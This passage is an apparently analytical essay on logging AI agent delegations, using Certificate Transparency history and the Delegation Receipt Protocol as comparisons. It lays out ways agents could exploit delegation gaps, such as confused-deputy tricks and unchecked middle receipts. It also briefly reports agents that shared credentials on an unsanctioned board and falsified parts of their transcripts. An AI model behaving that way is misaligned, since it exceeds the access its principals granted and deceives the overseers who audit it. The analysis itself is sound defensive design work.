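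Relaying and sharing don't break the limit on a single request, because each request still has to fit a valid token. A counter for the first grant also still works. But Alice can no longer tell who was behind a request, since the evidence points to the flight agent's key. That may be fair if the flight agent knowingly lent its access.

Blaming an agent for how its permission was used is less fair if another agent tricked it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy failure, in which an agent without permission asks an agent with permission to act, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. In a variant, the agent without permission launches a new agent to do the forbidden task.

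Information can also spread without a grant. *Subjects, Not Authors* acknowledges that its ceiling limits what a sub-agent can get from the server, but not what its parent tells it. If the planner has read Alice's passport details, it can repeat them to the hotel agent in an ordinary message.

The tools agents use today make credentials easy to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in the protocol's configuration files on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked. When an agent uses its owner's personal key, the service can't distinguish the agent from its owner, and there may be no first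 grant to log. These figures don't measure how often agents pass credentials to one another.

Better tokens can make copying harder, but stopping an agent from relaying requires control over which agents can communicate. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) make a similar point about older security systems in *Capability Myths Demolished*. If permissions work like copyable keys, a holder can give one to anybody. In the systems they favour, a program can pass on access only to programs it can already reach, so isolating a group of programs confines its authority. It is hard to isolate a travel agent this way because it has to browse the web and send email.

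Even agents meant to be isolated may find ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board, where they shared working credentials and passed assignments to one another. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. This large-scale delegation didn't depend on anyone issuing a grant. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed it from the agents' messages and transcripts, and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

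## How web certificates handled unlogged sub-issuers

Web security had a similar problem before AI agents existed. A certificate authority can let another organisation issue certificates, and the owners of the affected domains may not know that organisation exists. The engineers behind Certificate Transparency considered logging only the first of these delegations, as a first-grant log would, but eventually dropped the idea.

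### Authorities that create other authorities

Browsers rely on a list of root authorities that they trust. A root authority can make another organisation a subordinate authority by signing a certificate for it. A browser accepts a website's certificate if the signatures lead back to a root on the list:

```
root authority              the browser already trusts its key
  subordinate authority     the root signs this certificate
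    payroll.example.com     the subordinate signs this certificate
```

The subordinate signs with its own key and doesn't have to contact the root, so this is a form of offline re-delegation. Unless its certificate restricts it, the subordinate can issue certificates for any domain.

On 26 January 2012, the certificate authority Trustwave posted a notice that it would revoke the subordinate certificates it had issued to companies for managing encrypted traffic. Trustwave described issuing such certificates as common practice among authorities. The notice attracted wider attention eight days later, when Appelbaum (2012) pointed it out in a mailing list post, *the CA sub-CA smoking gun*.

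Trustwave said in a follow-up statement, now published under the name LevelBlue, that it had issued only one such certificate, to a private company that wanted to stop data leaks. When an employee visited a website, a device on the company's network connected to the site and made a new certificate in the site's name. The employee's browser accepted the certificate, so the device could read the traffic. Trustwave had audited the customer, and the signing key was in hardware from which nobody could extract it. These precautions kept the key in one place, but the certificate's owner could still sign for virtually any domain, according to Computerworld's *Trustwave admits issuing man-in-the-middle digital certificate, Mozilla debates punishment* (2012).

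Mozilla's *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates* records the argument over a request that Firefox stop trusting Trustwave. One participant asked how an authority could control what happens behind a customer's firewall. Another replied that an authority that can't control a subordinate shouldn't create one. Mozilla closed the request without removing Trustwave's roots. Removing them would have punished a company that had come forward voluntarily and might have encouraged others to keep quiet.

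The MCS Holdings case came to light without the authority disclosing it. Langley's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2015) reports that Google became aware on 20 March 2015 of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a root authority that almost all browsers trusted, had made MCS a subordinate. On 22 March, CNNIC explained that MCS had agreed by contract to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. But MCS had installed its signing key in an interception device like the one Trustwave's customer had. The device then issued certificates for domains MCS didn't own, according to Mozilla's explanation, cited in eWeek's *Google Blocks Bogus Digital Certificates for Several Web Domain*.

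Desktop Chrome and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected the certificates for Google's domains, because they had a built-in record of the keys Google used. Few other sites had this protection, called key pinning. Langley initially thought MCS had probably issued bad certificates for other sites too. By 1 April, Google and CNNIC believed there were no others, and that nobody had used the known ones outside MCS's test network. Google still decided to stop trusting CNNIC's roots, though Chrome would accept CNNIC's existing certificates for a limited time. CNNIC agreed to adopt Certificate Transparency for all its certificates before applying to be trusted again.

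CNNIC's limit existed only in a contract, so browsers could not enforce it. Certificates can carry such a limit in a field called a name constraint. If CNNIC had used this field to restrict MCS to MCS's own domains, a browser that checked the field would have rejected the Google certificates. An airline that checks attenuation rejects a purchase above the flight agent's limit in the same way.

### Logging the subordinate instead of its certificates

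A subordinate with a name constraint can do less harm, so it may need less supervision. According to the IETF's *State of Redaction*, a proposal to log such a subordinate instead of the certificates it issues entered the drafts of Certificate Transparency version 2 on 16 April 2014. The announcement, *I-D Action*, included a request for comments, especially from the authorities that had wanted the option. That July, Messeri (2014) wrote in *When are non-EE certificates expected to be logged?* that this option was the only case in which an entry for a subordinate would replace the entry for a website's certificate.

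Suppose that the owner of example.com runs a subordinate authority for its own servers. The root authority would log the subordinate's certificate once. The subordinate could then issue certificates for payroll.example.com, or any other name under example.com, without logging them, and browsers would accept the subordinate's entry as evidence. Draft 18 of the specification set three conditions for the subordinate's certificate:

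1. It must contain a marker stating that the certificates it issues may go unlogged.
2. It must name at least one domain for which the subordinate may issue certificates.
3. It must exclude all numerical internet addresses, so that the subordinate can't issue certificates for servers identified by address instead of by name.

MCS wouldn't have qualified, since Langley describes it as having the full authority of a public certificate authority. But the conditions didn't limit how broad the permitted domain could be. They would have allowed a subordinate that could issue certificates for any name ending in ".com", so any tighter limit had to come from other rules.

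The entry would have worked much like Alice's in a first-grant log. A monitor could learn the outer limit of the subordinate's authority, even before the subordinate issued anything, but not how many certificates the subordinate had issued or which servers they were for.

The option also had a practical weakness. *Misissuance of certificates* (Vik, 2015) quotes Rick Andrews of Symantec, then a large certificate authority, as writing that very large customers consistently couldn't use constrained subordinates because the list of domains they owned changed too often. Alice could have the same trouble if her planner needs a service she didn't think to include in her grant.

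### Privacy against detection

The proposal was part of a larger dispute about redaction, which means keeping all or part of a domain name out of the logs. Names such as "payroll" can reveal how a company arranges its network or what it is about to launch. Stradling and Messeri (2016) argued in *CT Domain Label Redaction* that publishing the full name leaks more than necessary, because people looking for suspicious certificates mainly need the registered domain, such as example.com.

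Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which collects the arguments on both sides, adds that manufacturers might not want competitors to count their internet-connected devices. Logging only the constrained subordinate would prevent this, but hiding part of each name would not, because every certificate would still have its own entry.

Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team opened a public discussion on 31 March 2016. In *Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016), he acknowledged that the domain system lets owners set the rules for names below their own, and that making every name public fits poorly with this. But if redaction were unlimited, an authority could log a certificate for "*.?.com", and nobody could tell whose domain it covered.

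Sleevi's compromise would have kept one label visible in front of the registered domain. An authority could log top.secret.example.com as "?.secret.example.com", but not as "?.?.example.com". Different teams may run a company's web and mail servers, and the team in charge of mail.example.com shouldn't be able to let an authority wrongly issue a certificate for www.example.com without the web team finding out. Ben Laurie suggested letting domain owners choose their own redaction policy and ask for certificates that hid too much to be revoked. Nick Lamb, who ran a private certificate authority, wanted no redaction at all. He predicted that authorities would abuse any exception and then claim the rules were too hard to follow.

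The objection that seems hardest to answer is about what happens after somebody notices a suspicious entry. The owner of example.com might find a certificate for "?.example.com" that it doesn't remember requesting, and it would need the full name to know which server is at risk. If the authority must get permission from whoever requested the certificate before revealing the name, an attacker can refuse. Without that requirement, somebody wrongly accepted as the domain's owner could expose names that the real owner wanted to hide. On its page, Mozilla concludes that no proposed procedure had balanced these risks. It also points out that anyone who obtains the full certificate can submit it to a log, which will then keep the name permanently.

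Hiding names was also technically awkward. Draft 18 replaced each hidden label with a hash computed from the label and an identifier of the certificate's key. Since the log entry also contained the identifier, a reader could test guesses such as "mail" or "vpn". Later ideas added a salt, but in November 2016 Messeri reported in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* that there was no agreement on what was feasible and that both certificate authorities and browser makers were unhappy.

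Bowen opposed redaction, writing the same month that the working group was about "transparency not translucency", but still favoured logging constrained subordinates as a way to protect privacy. Under this approach, some certificates would have no log entry, but every entry would be complete.

However, a domain owner can lose control of its subordinate. In *Intent to Remove* (2017), a discussion of another change to Chrome, Sleevi noted that a constrained subordinate may be the attacker, and that it chooses the dates on the certificates it issues. An intruder who took over example.com's subordinate today could issue a certificate for www.example.com dated last year. Without an entry for that certificate, the log couldn't show that the date was false. Backdated grants pose the same problem for a first-grant log.

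### Chrome's decision and the final specification

Chrome settled the question before the IETF did. Sleevi (2016) wrote in *Announcement* on 24 October 2016 that Chrome would require logging for all publicly trusted website certificates issued from October 2017. According to Mozilla's page, Chrome later moved the date to April 2018, partly to give more flexibility to organisations that manage their own authorities.

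Doug Beattie of the authority GlobalSign asked whether logging a constrained subordinate would satisfy the rule, and Sleevi said no. Beattie thought it would be fair to let an authority either reveal such a subordinate in a log or keep it private and log everything it issued, since Mozilla didn't then require authorities to disclose constrained subordinates. Sleevi replied that the Chrome team didn't currently think this was a good thing. Bowen supported the option of logging only the subordinate, but confirmed to another authority that Chrome would treat the certificates it issued as unlogged.

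Companies that wanted secrecy could still create a private root authority and install it on their own computers, or use Chrome's management settings to turn off the logging requirement for particular addresses on those computers. They could therefore use unlogged certificates with their own staff, but not with the general public.

On 21 December 2016, Messeri announced draft 23, which differed from draft 22 only in removing the option. Messeri noted that at least one browser maker had said it wouldn't implement the option. The removed text moved to a separate draft by Stradling and Messeri. The January 2017 version of that draft expired in July, and IETF minutes from the same month list redaction as on hold because its proponents weren't active.

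The final specification, RFC 9162, doesn't include the option. In it, Laurie and colleagues warn that people can use the logs to discover domain names that would otherwise be hard to find, so the privacy problem remains. The option seems to have failed mainly because a browser maker refused to support it and its advocates stopped pressing for it, not because anyone proved it unsafe.

### Storing the whole chain

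When a log accepts a certificate, its operator must store the whole chain used to check it, from the website's certificate through any subordinates to the root. Laurie and colleagues say this requirement is meant to stop an authority from avoiding blame by logging only part of the chain.

If someone logged one of the false Google certificates without the rest of its chain, readers would find a signature from MCS, a company most of them had never heard of, and CNNIC could deny any connection to it. If the entry also included CNNIC's signed certificate for MCS, readers could see that CNNIC had authorized MCS to issue certificates, and browser makers would know which root to act against.

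Under the specification, the operator also rejects chains that don't lead to an accepted root, which keeps out junk, and chains that exceed the length limit set by any certificate in them.

An inclusion proof covers the website's certificate and its issuer's public key, but not the certificates further up the chain, because the hash in the Merkle tree leaves them out. A log operator couldn't forge those certificates, because other authorities signed them, but it could fail to produce them without changing the root of the tree. A grant log could avoid this weakness by hashing the complete chain into each entry.

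Storing whole chains also reveals a subordinate only after one of its certificates reaches a log, so a subordinate whose certificates all stay on a private network may never appear. Browser makers' separate rules on disclosing subordinates matter for this reason. At least in 2016, the exemption Beattie described left a gap in those rules for constrained subordinates, so the public might see neither a constrained subordinate's own certificate nor the ones it had issued.

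The equivalent for Alice would be an entry for the fare checker's grant that also contained the grants above it. Like the chain a verifier receives, the entry would leave out the other branches.

### How far the comparison goes

The MCS case is a good argument for putting limits into tokens instead of relying on contracts. If the planner's operator only promises that the flight agent will spend no more than $300, the airline can't enforce the promise. The argument for making every later grant public is weaker, because agents differ from certificate authorities in several ways.

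A domain owner can usually recognise a bad certificate because it knows, or can find out, which certificates it requested. *State of Redaction* lists as an assumption that only the holder of a domain knows whether a certificate for it should exist. Alice can't check the grants under hers in the same way, because she asked the planner to choose its own helpers. If she saw an entry for the fare checker, she wouldn't know whether the flight agent had hired it for good reason or an intruder had added it. She would need other information to judge the entry, such as a list of approved operators.

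Agent grants could also be far more numerous and shorter-lived than certificates. Bowen counted more than 24.5 million distinct unexpired certificates in the logs in November 2016. If a million people had agents that each made 25 grants a day, they would create about 25 million grants every day. Laurie and colleagues wrote that the signed timestamps inside certificates were commonly in use for several years, so a domain owner who found a bad certificate after a week could still prevent most of the possible harm. A grant that lasts ten minutes would have expired long before then. The log could help Alice work out what had happened, but it probably couldn't help her stop it.

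Enforcement was also easier for certificates. Chrome's developers could set one rule for every website that wanted to reach Chrome's users, and a handful of browser makers could shut out an authority that misbehaved. Agents deal with many separate verifiers. If the airline refuses unlogged grants but its competitors accept them, the flight agent can book elsewhere. The airline also has a reason to accept them, since it earns money from the sale, although it may have to refund Alice if the purchase was unauthorised. A large payment network might be able to impose a common rule on purchases, but not on agents that only read data.

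Finally, the public has a stronger interest in certificates than in Alice's trip. Anyone who visits a website relies on its certificate, so strangers benefit when somebody finds a false one. Few people besides Alice, the companies involved and perhaps an investigator need to know that her flight agent hired a fare checker. Sleevi's point that domain owners have a right to set rules for their own names therefore applies more strongly to Alice, though it supports giving the choice to her, not to the planner.

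## Requiring every hop to be logged before it counts

The strictest way to make later hops visible is for verifiers to refuse a request unless every grant behind it is in a log. The flight agent could still sign a grant on its own machine for the fare checker, but the grant would be useless until somebody logged it.

This rule would fill two of the gaps in a first-grant log. Alice's monitor could find the fare checker's grant before the fare checker acted. The log's timestamps would also expose grants that an attacker had backdated.

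### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

The Delegation Receipt Protocol comes close to this rule. It calls each signed grant a receipt. Under Nelson's June 2026 version, Alice's trip would begin like this:

1. The planner's operator shows Alice the instructions it will give the planner, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window.
2. Alice signs a receipt that contains these terms and a hash of the instructions.
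3. The log's operator adds the receipt with a timestamp and returns an inclusion proof. The planner may not act until it has the proof.
4. The planner signs a sub-receipt for the flight agent, with fewer permissions and the hash of Alice's receipt. Alice doesn't have to sign it.
5. The planner logs the sub-receipt, and the flight agent can start work. The flight agent later makes a sub-receipt for the fare checker in the same way.

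Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks, one of which applies only to sub-receipts. When the fare checker tries to search, the software fetches the parent receipt, which is the flight agent's, from the log. If the parent isn't there, the software refuses the action. Otherwise, it verifies the parent's signature and compares the two receipts. The fare checker's time window must fall within the flight agent's, its permitted actions must all be among the flight agent's, and its receipt must repeat all of the flight agent's prohibitions.

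A sub-receipt must also permit strictly fewer actions than its parent. Shortening the time window alone doesn't meet this requirement. The rule stops an agent from handing over its whole job, but it can also block sensible handovers. An agent that may only search fares can't delegate unless that permission can be split into smaller ones, such as one for each route.

The default maximum depth is three. Alice's receipt has depth zero, the flight agent's has depth one and the fare checker's has depth two. Under the draft, software that creates receipts must refuse to make one at depth three, but software that checks them rejects only depths above three. The fare checker therefore couldn't properly delegate to another agent, but if it did anyway, the resulting receipt would pass the depth check.

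In the draft, the agent's own software does the checking. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent could ignore the result, and the full design adds protected hardware and operating-system controls to prevent this. It would be simpler for Alice if the airline ran the checks. The airline can check signatures, permissions and log entries, but it can't check whether the planner's current instructions match the hash Alice signed, because it doesn't have the instructions.

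Nelson submitted the first version of the draft on 26 April 2026, and the June version is the eleventh. Nelson wrote in the first abstract that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party", but in the current one claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator. In May, Nelson presented the draft to the IETF's supply-chain transparency group and asked for comments (Nelson, 2026, *Individual Submission*). The IETF's *References to draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts* lists a few other drafts that cite it as background. Nelson's company has an early prototype that passes 1,305 tests, though it only simulates the protected hardware. The draft is due to expire on 15 December 2026.

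### A middle receipt that nobody checks

The software compares a sub-receipt's permissions only with those of its immediate parent. It checks the parent against the grandparent only if somebody presents the parent for an action of its own. Suppose that the log contains these three receipts:

```
signed by       for             permitted actions
Alice           planner         search fares, book flights, book hotels
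planner         flight agent    search fares, book flights, transfer miles
flight agent    fare checker    transfer miles
```

Alice never gave anyone permission to transfer her airline miles. If the flight agent presented its receipt, the airline would compare it with Alice's and refuse. Instead, the fare checker presents the third receipt, whose parent is in the log, has a valid signature and permits transfers. The depth is two, so the airline accepts the request and transfers the miles.

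The limit on a single request holds only if every grant is a subset of its parent, but in this chain of three, the airline has checked only the last step. The planner doesn't need an accomplice, since it can create both sub-receipts with its own keys. It could extend its time the same way, by giving the middle receipt a later expiry date than Alice's.

Since all three receipts are public, a monitor that compared the second with the first would find the violation. That might be too late to save the miles, but it would show that the planner's receipt was the one that exceeded Alice's permissions.

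The airline can prevent the attack by comparing every receipt with its parent, all the way up to Alice's, which takes at most three comparisons when the maximum depth is three. Nelson may have intended this, since one passage in the draft describes an extra scope check for each hop in a longer chain. However, the instructions for the check explicitly tell verifiers not to repeat the full set of checks on earlier receipts.

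Another possibility is to compare the last receipt with the first. *Paper #3-Spec · Non-Human Identity Series* describes a check that uses the whole chain of parents and requires a sub-receipt's scope to be a strict subset of the root's. This would catch the transfer of miles, but it wouldn't enforce limits that agents add along the way. If the planner restricted the flight agent to flights, the flight agent could still write an unused middle receipt that allowed hotels, then a narrower one that the fare checker used to book a room. Alice's receipt permits hotels, so the last receipt would be within both its parent and the root.

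### Who signed it, and is it in the log?

The signature checks have a more basic problem. A verifier checks a sub-receipt's main signature with a public key contained in the same sub-receipt, which proves only that the author had some key. A second signature is supposed to tie the sub-receipt to the delegating agent, but it is optional, and the verifier checks it only if it is there. Read literally, the draft would let a stranger find Alice's receipt in the log and add a sub-receipt under it.

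Including the second signature doesn't help with the first handover. The verifier must check it with the key in the parent receipt, which here is Alice's. The planner doesn't have that key, so its genuine signature would fail the check. UCAN avoids this by naming the recipient's key in each delegation, but Nelson's receipts have no field for the recipient. Adding one would fix the signature check and also show Alice's monitor which agent received each grant.

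The 15 written checks also don't require an inclusion proof for the receipt that an agent presents. The verifier fetches the parent receipt from the log, so it knows the parent is there. The procedure for issuing receipts requires an agent to wait for its own inclusion proof, but a verifier that followed only the checks could accept an unlogged last hop, which the design should prevent. The airline would need to require a proof for every receipt in the chain.

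These faults can be fixed without changing the draft's basic idea. The airline could be sure that the log contained the whole chain of keys behind a request if each receipt included the recipient's key and had its own proof, and if there were a comparison at every step.

### Revocation through the same log

To revoke a receipt, Alice signs a revocation record and adds it to the log. She can also revoke the receipts below it. Since every usable sub-receipt is in the log, software can find all the descendants and revoke them one by one, including those for agents Alice has never heard of. If she revokes only the flight agent's receipt, the fare checker's remains valid. Nelson presents this as a way to remove one agent without disrupting others.

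A verifier checks whether the receipt an agent presents has been revoked, but doesn't check its parents. Suppose Alice revokes the flight agent's receipt and everything under it at noon. If the flight agent adds a new sub-receipt at 12:05, that receipt isn't on the revocation list, and its parent still has a valid signature. To catch this, the airline should check every receipt in the chain for revocation.

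Even then, a revocation takes time to reach verifiers. Nelson recommends that verifiers check for new revocations every 60 seconds when agents work in real time. By default, a verifier can use a saved copy of the revocations for up to an hour. The draft also recommends allowing five minutes for differences between clocks, so a receipt meant to last two minutes could work for seven minutes.

Verifiers can choose an offline mode in which they skip the revocation check and accept parent receipts supplied by the agent. Alice can forbid this for her receipt by setting a field that requires an online check. Another section of the draft seems to rule out offline mode altogether, because it requires agents to stop whenever the log or revocation status is unavailable.

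An agent may supply a parent receipt that has a valid signature but was never logged. The agent could show that each receipt was logged by sending an inclusion proof and a signed root with it. The airline could check these offline with the log's public key. Only the delegating agent needs to contact the log, and it can do so well before anyone uses the grant.

### A macaroon that needs the log's approval

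Macaroons could enforce a similar rule. In their 2014 paper, Birgisson and colleagues name auditing as one use of third-party caveats, which are conditions that another party must confirm by issuing a discharge. They don't describe a log of delegations, so the following design is derived from their paper.

When the travel company makes the planner's macaroon, it adds a caveat that only the log's operator can discharge. The agents add their usual restrictions after it:

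```
planner         n, c1, LOG
flight agent    n, c1, LOG, c2
fare checker    n, c1, LOG, c2, c3
```

The fare checker can't remove LOG, because it would need an earlier tag that it never had. The same is true of any agent that receives a macaroon derived from the planner's. Each request must therefore include a discharge from the log, even if the agent that sends it has never heard of Alice.

However, the log might not record every agent. Suppose the planner asks for a discharge and the log's operator records the planner. The planner can then pass the discharge to the flight agent with the derived macaroon, and the flight agent can pass it to the fare checker. All three macaroons contain the same caveat, so the same discharge satisfies each one. An agent binds a discharge to its macaroon only when it makes a request, so the fare checker can bind the planner's discharge to its own macaroon.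 The log would contain only the planner's entry, as a first-grant log would.

Birgisson and colleagues see this kind of sharing as an advantage in other settings. In their example, a browser with hundreds of macaroons for pictures on one service uses a single discharge to show that none of them has been revoked. A short expiry time wouldn't stop agents from sharing discharges, because the planner could keep fetching new ones for them all to use.

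The log's operator can stop agents from reusing each other's discharges by tying each discharge to the agent that requested it. If the planner's discharge has a caveat that requires a signature from the planner's key, the fare checker can use that discharge only if the planner signs the fare checker's requests. The fare checker can more easily get a discharge for its own key, which adds the fare checker to the log. The next agent doesn't inherit the signature requirement, because the requirement is in the discharge rather than the macaroon.

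This produces a list of the keys that used Alice's authority, but not a delegation tree. The caveat that reaches the log's operator is the same for every agent, so the operator can't tell whether the fare checker got its macaroon from the planner or the flight agent. The operator doesn't see the macaroon's restrictions either. The fare checker could send a copy of them, and the operator could make the discharge valid only for a macaroon with exactly those restrictions. Even then, the log would have no entry for a macaroon that nobody used, or for an agent that sent its requests through the flight agent.

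The macaroon version is easier to enforce than Nelson's. The travel company adds the caveat once, and its normal checks reject any request without a discharge. The log's operator also can't spend Alice's money, because it never receives a complete macaroon. But the operator can issue discharges without recording them, so the travel company has to trust the operator or also require an inclusion proof.

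### Contact with the log instead of the issuer

Both designs let an agent delegate without contacting the issuer. The planner doesn't have to wake Alice or ask the travel company for a new token. But the agent must reach the log before the new grant can be used, so neither design supports fully offline re-delegation.

A shared log addresses work across organisations better than it addresses Niyikiza's other reasons for avoiding the issuer, because no company has to approve another company's delegations. It doesn't help an agent that has lost its connection. That agent could still sign grants, but the recipients couldn't use them until they were logged.

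How much the log slows down rapid work depends on the evidence the airline accepts. A signed timestamp comes quickly, but an inclusion proof exists only after the log's operator has added the entry. Nelson requires the proof, which would be too slow for rapid work with an older certificate log that can take 24 hours to add an entry. Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters* reports that these logs were repeatedly at risk of missing the 24-hour deadline as they grew.

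A newer type, called a static log, is much faster. In a thread started by Valsorda (2026), *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, John Schanck put the usual maximum at one minute. If each agent had to wait for its own proof before delegating, the three grants behind a fare search could still take up to three minutes to log, while the search itself takes seconds.

A log built for agents could be faster still. Cloudflare Radar's page *Certificate Transparency for Cloudflare 'Nimbus2026'* lists an average response time of 158 milliseconds for that certificate log. If a grant log could add an entry and return a proof in that time, the three waits would total about half a second, which would hardly matter to agents that wait far longer for their language models. The planner could also log several sub-receipts at once.

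### How many entries?

Suppose a typical task involves one first grant, five grants from the first agent, and four from each of the five agents below it. That makes 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 grants. At a million tasks a day, a log of only first grants would receive a million entries a day, and a complete log would receive 26 million.

Cloudflare's Nimbus2026 log was growing by 610,214 entries an hour in July 2026, or about 14.6 million a day. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), citing Cloudflare, puts the total for all certificate logs at 10.94 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 122 million a day.

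| Log | Entries a day | Entries a second |
|---|---|---|
| First grants only, one million tasks | 1 million | 12 |
| Every grant, one million tasks | 26 million | 301 |
| Cloudflare's Nimbus2026 | 14.6 million | 170 |
| All certificate logs | 122 million | 1,407 |

The complete grant log would therefore receive entries nearly twice as fast as one large certificate log, but only about a fifth as fast as all of them combined. TechnologyChecker describes the 10.94 billion as certificates, but the figure probably counts the same certificate once for each log it is in. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says Let's Encrypt first issued over ten million certificates in a day in September 2025. Let's Encrypt issues more than half of all certificates, which suggests a total closer to 20 million new certificates a day. If each grant also went into three logs, the 26 million grants would become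 78 million entries.

So existing technology could probably handle a million tasks a day, but that is a small number if agents become a normal way to book travel or shop. A hundred million such tasks a day would produce 2.6 billion entries, about 21 times the current daily total for certificates.

Shorter grants would add to this. One passage in Nelson's draft bars an agent only from using the same receipt twice at the same moment, but another bars any second use within a session. Under the stricter reading, an agent that made 500 fare searches in one session would need 500 receipts. With macaroons, an agent that worked for half an hour would need six discharges if each lasted five minutes. If every agent worked that long, the log's operator would receive 156 million requests a day, or about 1,800 a second.

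Web security has already handled live checks on a large scale. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was answering over four billion requests a day, or about 50,000 a second, from browsers checking whether a certificate was still valid (ISRG, 2025). The main objection was privacy, because the requests revealed which websites people visited. Let's Encrypt has since closed the service. A log that agents must contact before acting could reveal similar information about their principals.

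Storage seems manageable. Nelson's example receipt would take roughly 2 KB, partly because the format includes an encoded copy of the receipt's contents. At that size, 26 million receipts a day would need 52 GB, or 19 TB over a year. An inclusion proof in a log with a year's worth of entries would contain at most 34 hashes, or about 1.1 KB. The fare checker's three receipts and their proofs would total about 9.3 KB. That exceeds the usual 8 KB limit on a web request's headers, so the agent would have to send them in the body of the request, or the airline would have to fetch them.

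### Keeping up with the log

Alice benefits from the entries only if a monitor reads them in time. This has been difficult even with certificate logs. Le Bihan (2025), in *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs*, described a log growing by about 2,700 entries a minute. Each request returned at most 256 entries, so a monitor needed about 0.174 requests a second to keep up. The operator allowed only 0.15 to 0.18. When Le Bihan's monitor fell behind, it couldn't catch up.

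At the same batch size, a monitor would need to make about 1.2 requests a second to keep up with a grant log that adds 301 entries a second. Under DigiCert's limit, it could read only about 15% of the entries. The operator could allow more requests or larger batches, but that costs money, and every new monitor adds to the load.

Stradling (2025) reported in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that the certificate search service crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on one log in April 2025. A backlog of that size in the grant log would put a monitor about three and a half days behind, so Alice's one-day grant would have expired before the monitor reached it. But another monitor, Cert Spotter, had no backlog for the same log, so monitors can keep up with busy logs.

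The log's operator could send Alice only the entries under her first grant, which would be 26 for a typical task, so she may not need a monitor that reads everything. She would then have to trust the operator not to leave any out, or the log would need a different kind of proof, one that shows the list is complete.

### When the log is down

If every grant must be logged before it counts, new grants can't take effect while the log is unavailable. Under Nelson's draft, agents must also stop using their existing grants, unless a recent saved copy of the revocations is enough to check them. The timestamps come from a separate service, and an outage there also prevents new receipts from taking effect.

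Certificates tolerate outages better than short-lived grants because they last longer. When Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026, mySites.guru (2026) explained that websites usually renew 90-day certificates with a month to spare, so an outage of a few hours rarely matters. A 12-hour outage would use up a meaningful part of the margin for six-day certificates, and a ten-minute grant has practically no margin.

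If the airline accepted log entries from any of five log operators, the planner could switch to another when one failed. But a monitor working for Alice would have to read all five logs. Nelson's sub-receipts identify their parent only by its hash, with no record of which log contains it, so the airline might have to search all five too. Nelson lists support for several operators as future work.

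Some actions could also continue without the log. The airline might let unlogged agents search fares during an outage but not buy tickets. This seems sensible because a mistaken purchase can cost Alice much more than a fare search. An attacker could exploit this exception by knocking the log offline, so it should cover only actions the airline is willing to allow without a complete record.

### Who would run it?

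Companies such as Google, Cloudflare and DigiCert run logs for certificates. For agents, the company that registers an agent could also run the log. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes this for AGTP, a planned protocol for agents' requests. It builds on SCITT, the IETF's work on public records for supply chains. In SCITT, a receipt is a log operator's signed proof that an entry is in the log, whereas Nelson's receipts are the grants themselves.

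Hood's log records when a company creates, suspends, reinstates, retires or revokes an agent's identity. It doesn't record delegations, although the format allows new types of entry. Only the company that runs the log can add entries, and it does so after the event. Hood argues that an agent therefore can't forge its own history. That seems right, but the company can still write or omit whatever it likes about its own agents.

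The draft also has a circular rule. The log entry must contain the agent's identity document and a hash of it. The company must then insert the log's receipt into the document and compute the agent's permanent identifier from the result. Adding the receipt changes the document, so the identifier can't match the hash in the log. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would solve this. The draft is an individual submission that was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

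If Hood's log also covered delegations, the flight agent would have to ask its own company to record each one. That company could refuse, as a server can in OAuth token exchange. Since Alice's agents come from different companies, the fare checker's chain might be spread across three logs. Hood's identity documents include the address of the log, so the airline would at least know where to look.

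If the airline insists on proof that a delegation was logged, a company that runs its own log can't leave the delegation out entirely. But it could show Alice's monitor a different version of the log that omits the fare checker. Hood suggests having outside witnesses countersign the log's root, so that Alice and the airline can check that they have the same version. The draft leaves the rules for choosing witnesses and the format of their signatures to a later revision. For grants, those rules matter more than who owns the servers, because the airline's requirement for proof doesn't give the operator a reason to show everyone the same log.

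## Recording the chain at use and limiting re-delegation

If verifiers only accept logged grants, agents can't make usable grants while the log is unreachable. Two weaker designs let agents keep delegating offline. In one, the airline records the chain that the fare checker presents. In the other, Alice's first grant limits how far the agents may delegate, so anyone who reads it knows how large the tree can get. The two designs can be used together to limit what agents can do and record what they did.

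### What the airline can record

The airline already receives and checks a signed chain when the fare checker asks for a fare. It could keep a copy, along with the request, the time and its decision, and send these to a log or to Alice. The agents wouldn't have to do anything new, and nobody would have to wait, because the airline could answer first and submit its entries in batches. It could hold the entries if the log were down. Five hundred searches with the same chain would need only one copy of the chain and 500 short entries that refer to its hash.

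Alice would then learn which keys acted for her, what limits applied at each hop, and whether anyone used the authority. The entries would also help a little in dating the grants. If the log receives a chain at 10:40, every grant in it must have existed by then, so an attacker who takes over the flight agent at 11:00 can't have made them. A grant that first appears at 11:05 could have been made before or after the takeover.

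Unused grants leave no entry. If the hotel agent never contacts a hotel, Alice won't find out that it could have. An attacker could also collect grants and hold them back, and she would have no chance to revoke them before their first use. A relayed request appears under the relaying agent's key, and an agent with two valid chains leaves a record only of the one it sends.

The record also comes too late to prevent anything, because the airline sees the chain only after the agents have delegated. The airline could write the entry before issuing the ticket, so that a crash couldn't leave a ticket without an entry. But Alice's monitor would have no time to object. Alice could dispute the purchase afterwards, but if the fare checker had read her passport details, she couldn't undo that.

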